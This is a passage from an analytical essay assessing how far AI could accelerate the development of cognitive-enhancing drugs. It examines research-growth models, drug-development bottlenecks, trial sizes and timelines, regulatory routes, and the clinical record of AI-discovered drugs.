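The human part grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimated that the AI part was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power available to run AI was increasing 2.5-fold and each unit of it was doing about ten times as much work. While AI contributes little, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as all human scientists, the total begins to grow almost as fast as the AI part.

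Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as a field matures and a second team working on a problem usually adds less than the first. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of technological progress in that time. In their cautious scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the projected growth still far exceeds it.

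A cognitive scientist replied that the comparison between people and AI was uneven. The growth rate for AI includes better computers and software, while the rate for people includes only the number of researchers, even though they get better computers too. The critic also doubted that the trends would last, because they depend on one another. Investors would probably buy less computing power if the software stopped improving. Many technologies also improve very fast before they slow down. The cost of reading a genome, for example, fell very fast before its decline slowed.

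The critic's other main objection was to using AI's test scores as evidence that it would soon match human researchers. AI has become much better at real research since then, so this objection is now somewhat weaker. The objection about uneven counting still stands, but it probably doesn't affect the conclusion much. The gap between ten-million-fold and 10,000-fold is so large that the calculation would still work even if the growth rate were well below the estimate.

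To allow for experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the required effort by ten. This is a bigger weakness, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If the bottlenecks are as strong as in Jones's model, extra thinking eventually stops helping. For example, if AI did a fifth of a scientist's work instantly and none of the rest, the scientist would get only 25 percent more done, however good the AI became at that fifth.

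MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to think that experiments would hold research back less than they do now. AI could reanalyze old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing and designing the best experiments. But their forecast is about technology as a whole. They point out that a century of progress could happen in a decade with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and similar fields moved fast enough. They expect less explosive progress in drug development, so someone could accept their whole argument and still expect to wait a long time for a cognitive enhancer.

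### Were the great discoveries really waiting to be made?

Amodei's argument is more useful here because it is about biology itself. But his evidence that discoveries "could have been made" earlier is retrospective, and discoveries nearly always look easier once we know the answer.

Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR in 1987, but they did not know what the sequences were for. Experiments did not show until 2007 that they help bacteria resist viruses, and the gene-editing method followed in 2012. For most of those 25 years, nobody could have connected the sequences to gene editing just by reading the literature, because the crucial facts were not in it. More intelligent scientists might have guessed the purpose and run the right experiments much sooner, so the example partly supports Amodei, but they would still have needed those experiments, which makes progress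 slower than if better ideas were enough.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) similarly think the popular theory that drug research has slowed because earlier scientists picked all the "low-hanging fruit" may underestimate how hard the old discoveries were.

Amodei's point about small, unpromising projects has a similar weakness. We remember the few that led to something like CRISPR and forget the many that led nowhere. To know whether money matters, we would have to compare the success rates of small and large projects, which he does not do. Repeated discoveries by the same people are better evidence of skill, although a scientist who has made one discovery also finds it easier to get money, good students and attention for the next.

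The published literature is also less reliable than his argument suggests. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes an analysis of 57 drug discovery projects, more than two thirds of which ran into major discrepancies with the published data and had to stop. In another analysis, researchers could reproduce the main findings of only 6 out of 53 landmark cancer studies. "Reproduce" has no agreed definition, so these figures are rough. Still, an AI that combined thousands of published results would include many false ones. It might be good at spotting suspicious results, but someone would have to repeat the experiments to be sure. Many laboratories could do that in parallel, so this is a less serious obstacle than a long chain of experiments.

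### Better tools, fewer drugs

The history of drug development is harder to reconcile with the claim that everything else follows from better tools. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold, which means the cost of each new drug doubled about every nine years. Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards because Moore's law describes how computer chips steadily improve.

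Over much of the same period, the tools improved enormously. Scannell and Bosley list some of the gains:

- In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times.
- DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s.
- Working out a protein's structure with X-rays came to need less than a thousandth of the labour it had needed 50 years earlier.
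- Testing a collection of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s.

Despite all this, drug candidates were more likely to fail in human trials than in the 1970s. Amodei also lists genome sequencing among the discoveries that drive biology forward.

Eroom's law does not refute him, because it measures only drugs per dollar, and biologists can learn a great deal without producing a drug. New medicines also have to compete with a growing number of good ones already on the market. And nobody knows how few drugs there would have been without the new tools. But the tools improved greatly, and new drugs, the output patients care about, still became more expensive. Anyone who predicts that the next set of tools will produce many more medicines should be able to explain why the last set did not.

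### Why a slightly better test can beat a much bigger search

Scannell and Bosley offer an explanation based on predictive validity, which is how well a result in a cell, animal or computer model predicts the result in humans. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 means the model ranks compounds exactly as human trials would and 0 means its ranking is useless.

Imagine 100 compounds, 10 of which would work in people. A company tests all of them on mice and keeps the 10 with the best scores. If the correlation between results in mice and results in people is 1, all 10 will work. At 0.9, about 7 will. At 0.3, only about 2 will, compared with an expected 1 if the company had chosen at random.

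The differences grow when a company uses several tests in a row. Scannell and Bosley calculated what happens with four tests, when one compound in ten would work and each test passes a tenth of the original range:

| Correlation | Compounds screened for each good one found | Share of the final choices that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 91 percent |
| 0.3 | About 739 | 48 percent |

Adding more weak tests is a poor substitute for using one good test. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good compound for every 14 screened, while three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70.

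Over much of the range studied, raising the correlation by just 0.1 improved a company's choices more than screening ten times as many compounds did. Most drug researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 as small, and the noise in their experiments would often hide it. Screening more compounds helps a lot when the test is already good and good compounds are very rare, but when the test is bad, it mostly finds more compounds that pass the test without being good drugs.

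These results come from a mathematical model, and most of the real correlations are unknown. But the model gives a plausible account of how research could become less productive while its tools improved. If chemists could suddenly test a thousand times as many compounds on a protein, they might still end up worse off if those tests predicted patients' responses less well than the older animal tests had. Scannell and Bosley also suggest that disease models that predict human results well soon lead to good drugs. There is then less reason to study those diseases, so the ones left to study are those with bad models.

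If they are right, much of the current hope for AI in drug discovery focuses on the wrong step. An AI that designs ten times as many promising molecules would add little if the next step were a mouse test that barely predicts how those molecules affect people.

Amodei reasonably replies that AI could develop cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict human results more accurately, which would reduce the number of attempts needed in trials. Scannell and Bosley partly agree, since they think the rate at which scientists create valid models may be the main limit on the productivity of drug research. Better models are the kind of broadly useful tool that Amodei expects AI to invent.

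It is hard to tell whether a new model is better. To measure its predictive validity, researchers have to compare its results with results in people. For many cancers, they have decades of trials to use. Where they have few human results, they may check the new model against an old one instead, but the two can agree and both be wrong about people. Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can even make decisions worse if it closely matches the first test but correlates only weakly with human results. A simulation trained mostly on mice could easily be such a test.

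### What is different about the brain

Amodei writes that the same framework applies to neuroscience "for the same reasons". The first step of his argument seems to hold there. Scientists did not understand how neurons fire until the 1950s, and new tools have driven much of the progress since. Besides optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, he mentions CLARITY, a method for making brain tissue transparent, and expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that an ordinary microscope can show finer detail. Researchers can develop tools like these in parallel, so the claim that many discoveries are independent probably holds too.

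But these tools work mainly in animals or in preserved tissue. Researchers can rarely record single neurons in a living person, because they usually need a patient who is having brain surgery for some other reason. Scanners work on healthy volunteers, but each point in the image blends the activity of a very large number of neurons. Scientists therefore have no good way to see which circuits change when a healthy adult solves a problem faster. This problem combines two of Amodei's five limits, data and human constraints. He thinks better tools for living people would bring rapid progress, and they might, but someone must first invent them and show that they are safe enough for healthy volunteers.

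Animals are also poor substitutes for people in brain research, even when the problem is a disease. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* reports that only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over to randomised trials in people. For stroke, there was no evidence that it carried over at all, despite massive investment. A stroke in a mouse at least resembles a stroke in a person. Mice can't do algebra or plan a career, so researchers who want to improve human reasoning have to test a simpler ability in mice, such as remembering the way through a maze. The results can be misleading, as they were for the mouse that learned simple things quickly but failed at an elaborate puzzle.

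In Scannell and Bosley's terms, the correlation between a maze test and human reasoning might be 0.5 or close to 0. Measuring it would require an archive of compounds tested on healthy people, which nobody has yet.

Enhancers partly avoid this problem because developers can test them on healthy volunteers from the start. If a compound is already known to be safe and acts within hours, researchers can measure its effects directly in people, so the predictive validity of other models matters much less. AI could suggest which existing compounds to try and in what combinations, and many groups could run such tests at once. This would not work for compounds that take months to change the brain, or for new ones that have not passed safety tests.

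A more basic problem is that scientists have no agreed theory of what to change. In a footnote, Amodei acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether intelligence is one general ability or a collection of separate ones. If the abilities are separate, a drug that improved memory might do nothing for reasoning, and general enhancement would require several projects.

Amodei's theory, which he takes from AI, is that a simple goal and a lot of data can produce very complex abilities. He thinks this explains at a high level how intelligence works and how it evolved so easily, and he believes neuroscientists have not fully absorbed the idea. It may well help them understand how the brain learns, but it is less clear that it would help anyone design a pill. AI developers make their systems more capable largely by making them bigger and training them for longer, whereas an adult's brain has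 already finished growing and has been learning for decades. A drug would have to improve the brain in some other way, perhaps by helping it learn faster from new experience, and the theory does not identify a molecule that would do that.

Amodei gives little evidence for the two steps that matter most for an enhancer. The first is that a shortage of talent holds neuroscience back. He cites CRISPR as an advance in biology that people could have made decades earlier with the knowledge they had, but he gives no such example for the brain. The second is that useful treatments follow once the tools exist. Neuroscientists have used optogenetics for about twenty years and have learned a lot about mouse brains from it, but it has not yet led to a drug that makes healthy people think better.

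## How long drug development takes and how far it could be shortened

A new drug usually takes eight years or more to go from its first human dose to approval, and most are never approved. AI that finds good compounds faster would shorten the work before the first dose, so its effect on the total development time depends on how long the other stages take.

### How long each stage takes now

*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) used FDA review documents to measure the time from first human study to approval for innovative drugs the agency approved between 2010 and 2020. Start dates could be found for 405 of the 440 drugs. The median time was 8.3 years and remained stable over the decade. *Accelerating Drug Development* (Smith, Hart and colleagues) used a commercial database to time drugs first approved anywhere in the world between 2020 and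 2024. It found a median of about 8 years, excluding COVID-19 products as exceptional.

Brain drugs take about as long. *Expedited pathway portfolios, trial complexity, and FDA approval timelines* (Sayed, Ezzelarab and Huy, 2026) uses FDA records on 59 neurology drugs approved between 2015 and 2024. The median drug spent 6.5 years in human testing before its maker applied for approval, and the FDA's review took a median of 362 days. The median total was 7.5 years, but a quarter of the drugs took more than 12 years.

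The trade association BIO breaks the path down by stage, using 9,704 development programmes at 1,779 companies from 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Average length | Programmes that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52 percent |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29 percent |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58 percent |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91 percent |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | 7.9 percent |

Phase 2 is the longest stage and the one where most drugs fail, because it is usually the first test of whether a drug works in people.

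Drug development has not become faster recently. IQVIA, which runs clinical trials and sells data about them, reports a median of 10 years for 2025 in *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) says timelines matched the longest of the past decade and attributes this to longer trials, slow recruitment and longer gaps between trials. Those gaps grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Many drug companies were already using AI by then, but Roland saw its effect in some small companies' success rates, not in overall speed.

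Preclinical work is harder to time because nobody has to register its start date. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 14 years from the first idea to launch, with 8 to 10 of them in human testing and review, which leaves 4 to 6 years for the earlier work. An older IQVIA Institute analysis found an average of 12.8 years between patent filing and US launch for drugs launched from 1996 to 2015.

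All these figures are measured from when someone already has an idea for a drug. *Timelines of translational science* measures from a much earlier point, when research on the underlying technology takes off, and reports a median of 36 years to the first approved drug. Human trials took only about 8 of those years. An enhancer that works through an undiscovered mechanism would face this longer timeline, and a great increase in scientific talent could save the most time in the early research.

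### The odds that a drug succeeds

Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) gives newer approval odds from the database that BIO used. In early 2024, a drug entering phase 1 had a 6.7 percent chance of approval. The chance was 5.3 percent in neurology and 8.8 percent in psychiatry.

Schuhmacher and colleagues got a much higher success rate, 14.3 percent, by counting compounds rather than programmes. For each of 18 large companies, they compared the number of compounds in human trials between 2006 and 2022 with the number of new drugs approved. A drug tested against five diseases and approved for one counts as a success under this method, but as one success and four failures in a count of programmes. The 14.3 percent is an average of the companies' separate rates; pooling all 2,092 compounds and 274 approvals gives 13.1 percent.

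The lower figures suit an enhancer better, because its developer needs the compound to work for one particular purpose. But they may not be exact, since databases curated by the drug industry may suffer from selection bias, as Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) warned in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*.

The closest track record for enhancers comes from drugs meant to improve thinking in people with schizophrenia, who often have trouble with memory and attention. Keefe (2025), a psychologist who has helped run many of these trials, counts 50 molecules that companies have taken into phase 1 for this purpose since 2000. Of these, 39 reached phase 2, fewer than five showed a benefit there, and two went on to phase 3. The first, encenicline, failed. The second, iclepertin, then failed in three trials with 1,840 adults, according to Fierce Biotech's *Boehringer's phase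 3 schizophrenia program misses primary goal*. Healthy brains may respond differently, but 25 years of this work produced no approved drug.

### What happens when AI speeds up only one stage

Suppose a drug takes 5 years of preclinical work, 7 years of human testing and 1 year of review, or 13 years in all. If AI makes the preclinical work ten times faster, that stage shrinks to half a year and the total falls to 8.5 years, so the whole process becomes only about one and a half times as fast.

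Computer engineers know this result as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it to show how little a program gains when only part of it runs faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the improved stage took, and s is how many times faster that stage becomes. In the example, f is 5/13 and s is 10, which gives a speedup of 1.53, the same as 13 years divided by 8.5 years.

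By the same formula, speeding up preclinical work alone could make the whole process at most 1.63 times faster, because the other stages would still take 8 years. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to speed up stages that account for at least 90 percent of the time, and preclinical work accounts for only 38 percent.

| Change | Preclinical | Human testing | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
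| None | 5 years | 7 years | 1 year | 13 years |
| Preclinical work ten times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Human testing also takes half as long | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Review also takes 0.2 years | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

The last schedule takes about a third as long as today's. Nearly all the time it saves beyond the 8.5-year schedule comes from shorter human testing, which AI can't achieve just by designing better molecules.

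Even the tenfold speedup in preclinical work is generous, since some of that work takes a fixed amount of time, such as studies in which animals take a drug every day for six months. For multiple sclerosis, *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* reports a median of 4 years between a drug's first animal study and its first trial in patients. Better planning might remove much of that time, but getting below half a year would usually mean replacing the longer animal studies.

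### Would a powerful enhancer get through trials faster?

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of evidence to detect any benefit. He therefore expects strong drugs to get through trials faster. Sample-size calculations support his reasoning, since a trial needs fewer participants to detect a larger effect.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group. (The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance.) That means 400 people per group for d = 0.2, 64 for d = 0.5 and 25 for d = 0.8. Because d is squared, a drug with twice the effect can be tested on a quarter as many people. If the clinics running a trial recruit 40 people a month, filling both groups takes 20 months for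 d = 0.2 and about five weeks for d = 0.8.

Today's brain trials are about the right size for testing weak drugs. Sayed and colleagues found a median of 427 participants in the trials that supported neurology approvals. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, can detect an effect of about d = 0.27. Keefe puts the largest cognitive benefit among the successful Alzheimer's drugs at d = 0.36.

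But recruitment is only part of a trial's length. Participants in the iclepertin trials took the drug or a placebo for 26 weeks, according to Psychiatric Times (2025). Enrolling fewer people would not have shortened that period. The test of benefit could be much shorter for an enhancer that works within hours, but not for one that slowly changes how the brain learns.

A high score on one test may not satisfy regulators either. According to Keefe, the FDA has required companies developing drugs for cognition in schizophrenia to test seven areas of thinking, partly so that they could not report only the tests on which their drug did well. This precaution is sensible because methylphenidate and caffeine can improve attention while increasing impulsive errors. The FDA also wanted a second measure showing that patients functioned better, since nobody could say what a small gain in test scores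 meant for their lives. It would be easier to argue that a large gain matters. Someone would still have to develop a measure of functioning for healthy adults and persuade the FDA to accept it. Keefe notes that the agency had taken 66 proposed outcome measures into its qualification programme and qualified only five, none of them a cognitive test.

Past approvals give a rough idea of how much time strong results save. In Brown and colleagues' analysis, a typical drug took 9.1 years to get from its first human trial to approval. Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit such as shrinking tumours, took about 3 years less. Drugs with a breakthrough designation, which requires early results suggesting a substantial improvement over existing treatments, took about 1.3 years less, though the true saving could be close to zero. These are correlations, and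 the drugs also differed in other ways. Even the larger saving is only about a third of the 9.1 years, far short of a tenfold speedup.

An enhancer might not get even that, because the FDA reserves these programmes for drugs that treat serious conditions, and average intelligence isn't one. A developer could qualify by first testing the drug on a disease, but neurology drugs seldom get accelerated approval. Only 6 of Sayed and colleagues' 59 neurology drugs had it, compared with 58 of 136 cancer drugs. Doctors can measure a tumour's response within weeks, but they have no equally quick and trusted way to tell whether someone's thinking will stay improved for years.

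### What a small trial can't show

A trial with 25 people in each group could prove that a drug works but reveal almost nothing about its dangers. Regulators therefore set a separate minimum for safety, which doesn't shrink when a drug works better. The FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), an international guideline for drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening, recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and at least 100 for a year.

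These minimums are not very demanding. As a rule of thumb, if nobody in a group of n people suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Testing a drug on 1,500 people could therefore miss a harm that affects one in 500 users, or 20,000 people if 10 million took the drug. If only 100 people are observed for a full year, a harm that takes that long to appear could affect 3 percent of users without anyone noticing. Since the users would be healthy, a regulator could ask for much more than the minimum.

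More money or more intelligence can speed up recruitment for a safety study, and the year of treatment can run alongside other trials, but that year can't be shortened. Harms that appear only after ten years of daily use would almost certainly still be unknown at approval on any of these schedules, as they are for most drugs now.

### The fastest precedents

Of the 405 drugs Brown and colleagues timed, the fastest was osimertinib, a lung cancer drug that went from its first human trial to accelerated approval in 984 days, or 2.7 years. Sotorasib, another lung cancer drug, took about 2.8 years. Its maker, Amgen, started with a well-known target and ran phase 1 straight into phase 2. The FDA approved the drug because tumours shrank in about 36 percent of patients, but Amgen had to run confirmatory trials afterwards.

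Elexacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that people take daily for years, is a better precedent for an enhancer. It got full approval in 1,043 days without the accelerated route. It was part of Vertex's fourth cystic fibrosis product, and each of the earlier ones had spent more than 2,000 days in human testing. By then, Vertex had learned how to run these trials and what regulators wanted. The developer of the first strong enhancer would have no such experience, but the second or third enhancer might be developed much faster.

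The 4.2-year schedule allows 3.7 years for human testing and review together. That is possible, but nearly every developer has taken longer. In Smith and colleagues' data, the fastest tenth of cancer drugs took up to 4.9 years, and the fastest tenth of drugs for infections took up to 4.3.

COVID-19 vaccines were far faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December, eleven months later. Several things made this possible:

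- Researchers already knew the target. Years of work on the related viruses behind SARS and MERS had shown that a vaccine should train the immune system against the spike protein, and how to keep that protein in the right shape.
- Companies overlapped stages that they normally run in sequence. They began large trials soon after the first safety results and manufactured doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked, with governments carrying much of the financial risk.
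- Scientists shared data unusually freely, which *Precision cardiovascular medicine* credits with helping to speed up the RNA products.
- The FDA accepted about two months of typical follow-up for emergency authorisation. Full approval came in August 2021, after longer observation.

The vaccine trial also shows that a treatment with a large effect can still need a large trial. Pfizer's vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases, but the company enrolled more than 43,000 people because few of them would catch the disease during the trial. The main analysis included only 170 cases. An enhancer trial would be easier in this respect because every participant would have a test score.

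With enough money, an enhancer developer could copy the overlapping stages and early manufacturing, but not the rest. Nobody knows the right target for better reasoning, and no emergency would justify approval after two months. People also received a couple of vaccine doses rather than a daily pill, yet doctors recognised the rare heart inflammation that some vaccines cause, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

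The FDA has also tried to shorten its reviews. In June 2025 it announced national priority vouchers, meant to cut review times from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 drugs with vouchers, of which 12 have been approved, several at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have been. The vouchers did not change the legal standard of evidence or shorten the trials, and some of the products were not entirely new, such as a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

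The FDA has therefore completed reviews in 0.2 years, as in the fastest schedule, but such fast reviews may not continue. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the programme, though the health department denies this. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, had called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (quoted in RAPS's *DIA*). The agency also had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). AI could help reviewers read applications, but even a perfect review system would save at most one of the original 13 years.

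### Many attempts at once

All these schedules are for a drug that succeeds. If a programme entering phase 1 has a 6 percent chance of success, which is between Citeline's figures for neurology and for all drugs, it will probably fail however fast it goes. Running many programmes at once improves the odds. If the programmes are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − 0.94ⁿ, or 46 percent for ten programmes and 95 percent for fifty.

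Testing many candidates at once is the best argument for optimism about an early enhancer. AI could supply fifty candidates far more easily than fifty teams of chemists could, and testing them in parallel adds cost but little time. At BIO's pass rates, about 26 of the fifty would go on to phase 2 trials and 7 or 8 to phase 3. A rich company or a government could pay for that.

However, the calculation assumes that the programmes fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that all fifty rest on one theory of how to improve cognition. The theory has a 20 percent chance of being right. If it is right, each drug has a 30 percent chance of success, and if it is wrong, none of them works. Each programme on its own still has 6 percent odds, but the combined odds look very different:

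| How the programmes are related | Ten programmes | Fifty programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 46 percent | 95 percent |
| Spread evenly over five separate theories | 42 percent | 66 percent |
| All based on one theory | 19 percent | 20 percent |

When fifty programmes are based on the same theory, the last forty add less than one percentage point. A developer would do better with ten programmes based on five theories.

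Drug makers have made this kind of concentrated bet before. Nine of the programmes Keefe describes, including encenicline, acted on the same brain receptor, the alpha-7 nicotinic receptor, and all nine failed. That alone proves little, since nine independent programmes with a 6 percent chance each would all fail more than half the time. The whole field's record is stronger evidence, because if 50 independent molecules each had a 6 percent chance, the probability of no approvals would be only about 5 percent. A few of the newer molecules might still succeed, but the most likely explanations for the lack of approvals are that the odds were worse than 6 percent or that many of the programmes made the same mistakes.

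Programmes can share mistakes in other ways. Fifty candidates that target different molecules may all come from the same misleading mouse test. Copies of one AI model given the same papers might also favour the same theory, unless users direct them to pursue different ones. *The estimated annual financial impact of gene therapy in the United States* accounts for this sort of dependence by assuming a 90 percent correlation between gene therapy programmes, because the treatments use similar delivery methods.

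If every programme in the first round fails, speed becomes valuable again. A team on the 4.2-year schedule could learn from the failure and finish a second attempt after 8.4 years in total, about when a team on the 8.5-year schedule would finish its first.

### Ways around the full path

**Repurposing** means testing a drug for a new use when doctors already use it for something else. The developer can skip most preclinical work and often phase 1. If phase 1 takes a quarter of the seven years of human testing, as BIO's averages suggest, these savings cut the 13-year schedule to a little over six years. An academic group could get a first answer within a year about whether a fast-acting drug helps.

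The drawback is that developers can choose only from existing drugs, and evidence that a drug is reasonably safe is little evidence that it will work for a new use. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* follows 83 drugs that researchers took from injury studies in rodents to trials in people. Regulators had approved 29 of them, including some statins, for another use but not for the injury. Only three were new drugs that won approval for the use tested. The safety record may not fully apply to the new use either, since it usually comes from patients who took the drug at other doses, for other lengths of time, or at other ages. And once a drug's patent has expired, few companies will pay for a large trial whose results would help every manufacturer.

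**Off-label use** saves the time and cost of a second approval. Healthy people could start taking a new dementia drug as soon as it reached pharmacies, if doctors would prescribe it. The drug would first have to go through full development and approval for a disease, with the usual odds of failure. But the disease could make it eligible for the FDA's faster programmes, so this may be the quickest legal route to a new enhancer in the United States.

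Healthy users would take the drug without evidence about people like themselves. The trials would have measured its benefits in patients, whose brains may respond differently, and regulators would have weighed its side effects against a serious illness. The manufacturer would not be allowed to advertise the drug as an enhancer, so it would have little reason to pay for a trial in healthy people. Millions of them could take it for years without anyone comparing them with a placebo group.

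**Permissive jurisdictions** let people buy drugs that stricter regulators have not approved. Five of the 83 drugs in the rodent study had approval only in some regions. A 2025 Montana law goes further by letting licensed clinics offer experimental drugs that have completed phase 1. In the 13-year schedule, a customer there could get a drug about 6 years early.

During those years, researchers find out whether drugs work. According to BIO, only about 15 percent of drugs that pass phase 1 are eventually approved. Most of the drugs such a clinic could sell would therefore never be approved, sometimes because companies dropped them for commercial reasons but often because they did not help. The clinics could produce useful evidence early if they recorded results carefully and compared users with a placebo group, but customers who pay for a drug seldom want the placebo.

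**Self-experimentation** can avoid nearly all the waiting. Someone who obtains a compound can take it today, and AI could help them choose the dose and analyse the results. To test whether it works, they can put the drug and a placebo in identical capsules, have a friend randomise the order, and take the same kind of test every day. The sample-size rule then applies to days instead of people. If the drug improves scores by half of their normal day-to-day variation, they need about 64 days on the drug and 64 on placebo to detect the effect.

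This works only for drugs that act quickly and wear off by the next day. The order has to be random because scores also rise with practice. The result applies to one person, and it can't show whether the drug harms one user in 500 or causes harm that builds up over years. If the compound has never been tested in animals, the first sign of danger could be an injury to the experimenter.

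## How AI-discovered drugs have done in human trials

Companies have been testing AI-discovered drugs in people for several years, but the FDA had not approved any by October 2026, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that works on AI for drug companies. The results so far suggest that AI shortens the work before the first human dose, but do not yet show that the drugs are more likely to help patients.

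### What counts as AI-discovered

Regulators have no category for AI-discovered drugs, and trial registries do not record whether anyone used AI, so anyone counting these drugs has to decide how much AI involvement qualifies. AI may have found the target, designed the molecule, matched an old drug to a new disease, or only sped up a search that chemists were already running.

The best-known count comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Meier, Markey and van Langen, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, present it as a first analysis of the drugs of "AI-native" companies, meaning firms built around AI from the start. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports two later totals:

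| Count | What it includes | Drugs that had entered trials |
|---|---|---|
| BCG, 2024 | New molecules, vaccines and antibodies from AI-native companies, old drugs given new uses, and drugs aimed at AI-discovered targets | 75 since 2015 |
| Cancer conference analysis, 2026 | "AI-enabled" drugs at 63 companies | 117 |
| Medspark, a tracking site, early 2026 | "AI-designed" programmes now in trials | More than 173 |

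These totals can't show growth over time. The 2026 conference analysis found 8 drugs that had completed phase 2, but two years earlier BCG had already counted 10 with phase 2 results. The number of drugs that have completed phase 2 can't fall, so the two teams must have used different definitions.

AI-discovered drugs are a small part of the industry by any of these counts. BCG's researchers found that 67 of the 6,147 drugs then in clinical development, about 1 percent, were AI-discovered molecules. Only 24 involved a target that AI had discovered. The number of AI-discovered targets matters more for a cognitive enhancer, because nobody knows which target such a drug should act on.

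### The success rates

*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs in BCG's sample that had finished phase 1 succeeded, or about 87 percent. The usual historical range is 40 to 65 percent. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the true rate were 65 percent, a group of 24 drugs would do this well only about once in 75 tries.

Four of 10 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 2 trials. Most accounts call this ordinary because they compare it with a historical average of about 40 percent. The data firm PitchBook compared it with an industry average of 29 percent and called it an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI-discovered drugs do better than either average. If their true success rate were 29 percent,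 four or more out of ten would still succeed about a third of the time. The result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

IQVIA's 2026 figures show the same pattern in a different sample. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in phase 1, well above the rate for similar companies' other programmes. In phase 2, the two groups succeeded at about the same rate. Roland points out that if AI were merely getting weak drugs into trials sooner, the AI-enabled programmes should have failed more often in phase 2, and they did not. His sample was also small, and success rates for the whole industry did not change.

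One possible explanation is that AI has become good at making molecules that are safe and behave predictably in the body, without becoming better at choosing targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, argues that phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests the choice of target.

BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 failed this way in a 28-day phase 2a trial with 91 adults. The drug was safe enough but did not meet its goals for reducing itching and inflammation. The phase 1 pattern also has exceptions. Schrödinger, which designs drugs with physics-based software, stopped developing a cancer drug in August 2025 after it killed two people in phase 1.

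The phase 1 advantage may also be partly due to the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes use familiar biology and chemistry, which makes unpleasant surprises less likely whether or not AI designs the molecule. Roland's sample fits this explanation, since the largest share of its programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. A fair test would compare AI-designed drugs with conventional drugs for the same targets, but none of these studies did.

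Companies also influence the numbers by choosing which drugs to call AI-discovered and how to explain the ones they drop. Many people consider DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its developers abandoned it in 2022, after phase 1. It could count as a success because it had a favourable safety profile in that phase, or as a failure because it never reached phase 2.

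If BCG's rates held up, about 35 of every 100 AI-discovered drugs would pass phases 1 and 2, compared with 16 to 26 at ordinary rates. ProMarket reports that BCG considered the net effect positive but modest, and had to assume that AI-discovered drugs would do as well in phase 3 as other drugs.

### Rentosertib, with an AI-chosen target

Rentosertib is the most informative case because AI supplied both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. The company's software picked out a protein called TNIK as the target, and its generative model then proposed molecules to block it. A lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

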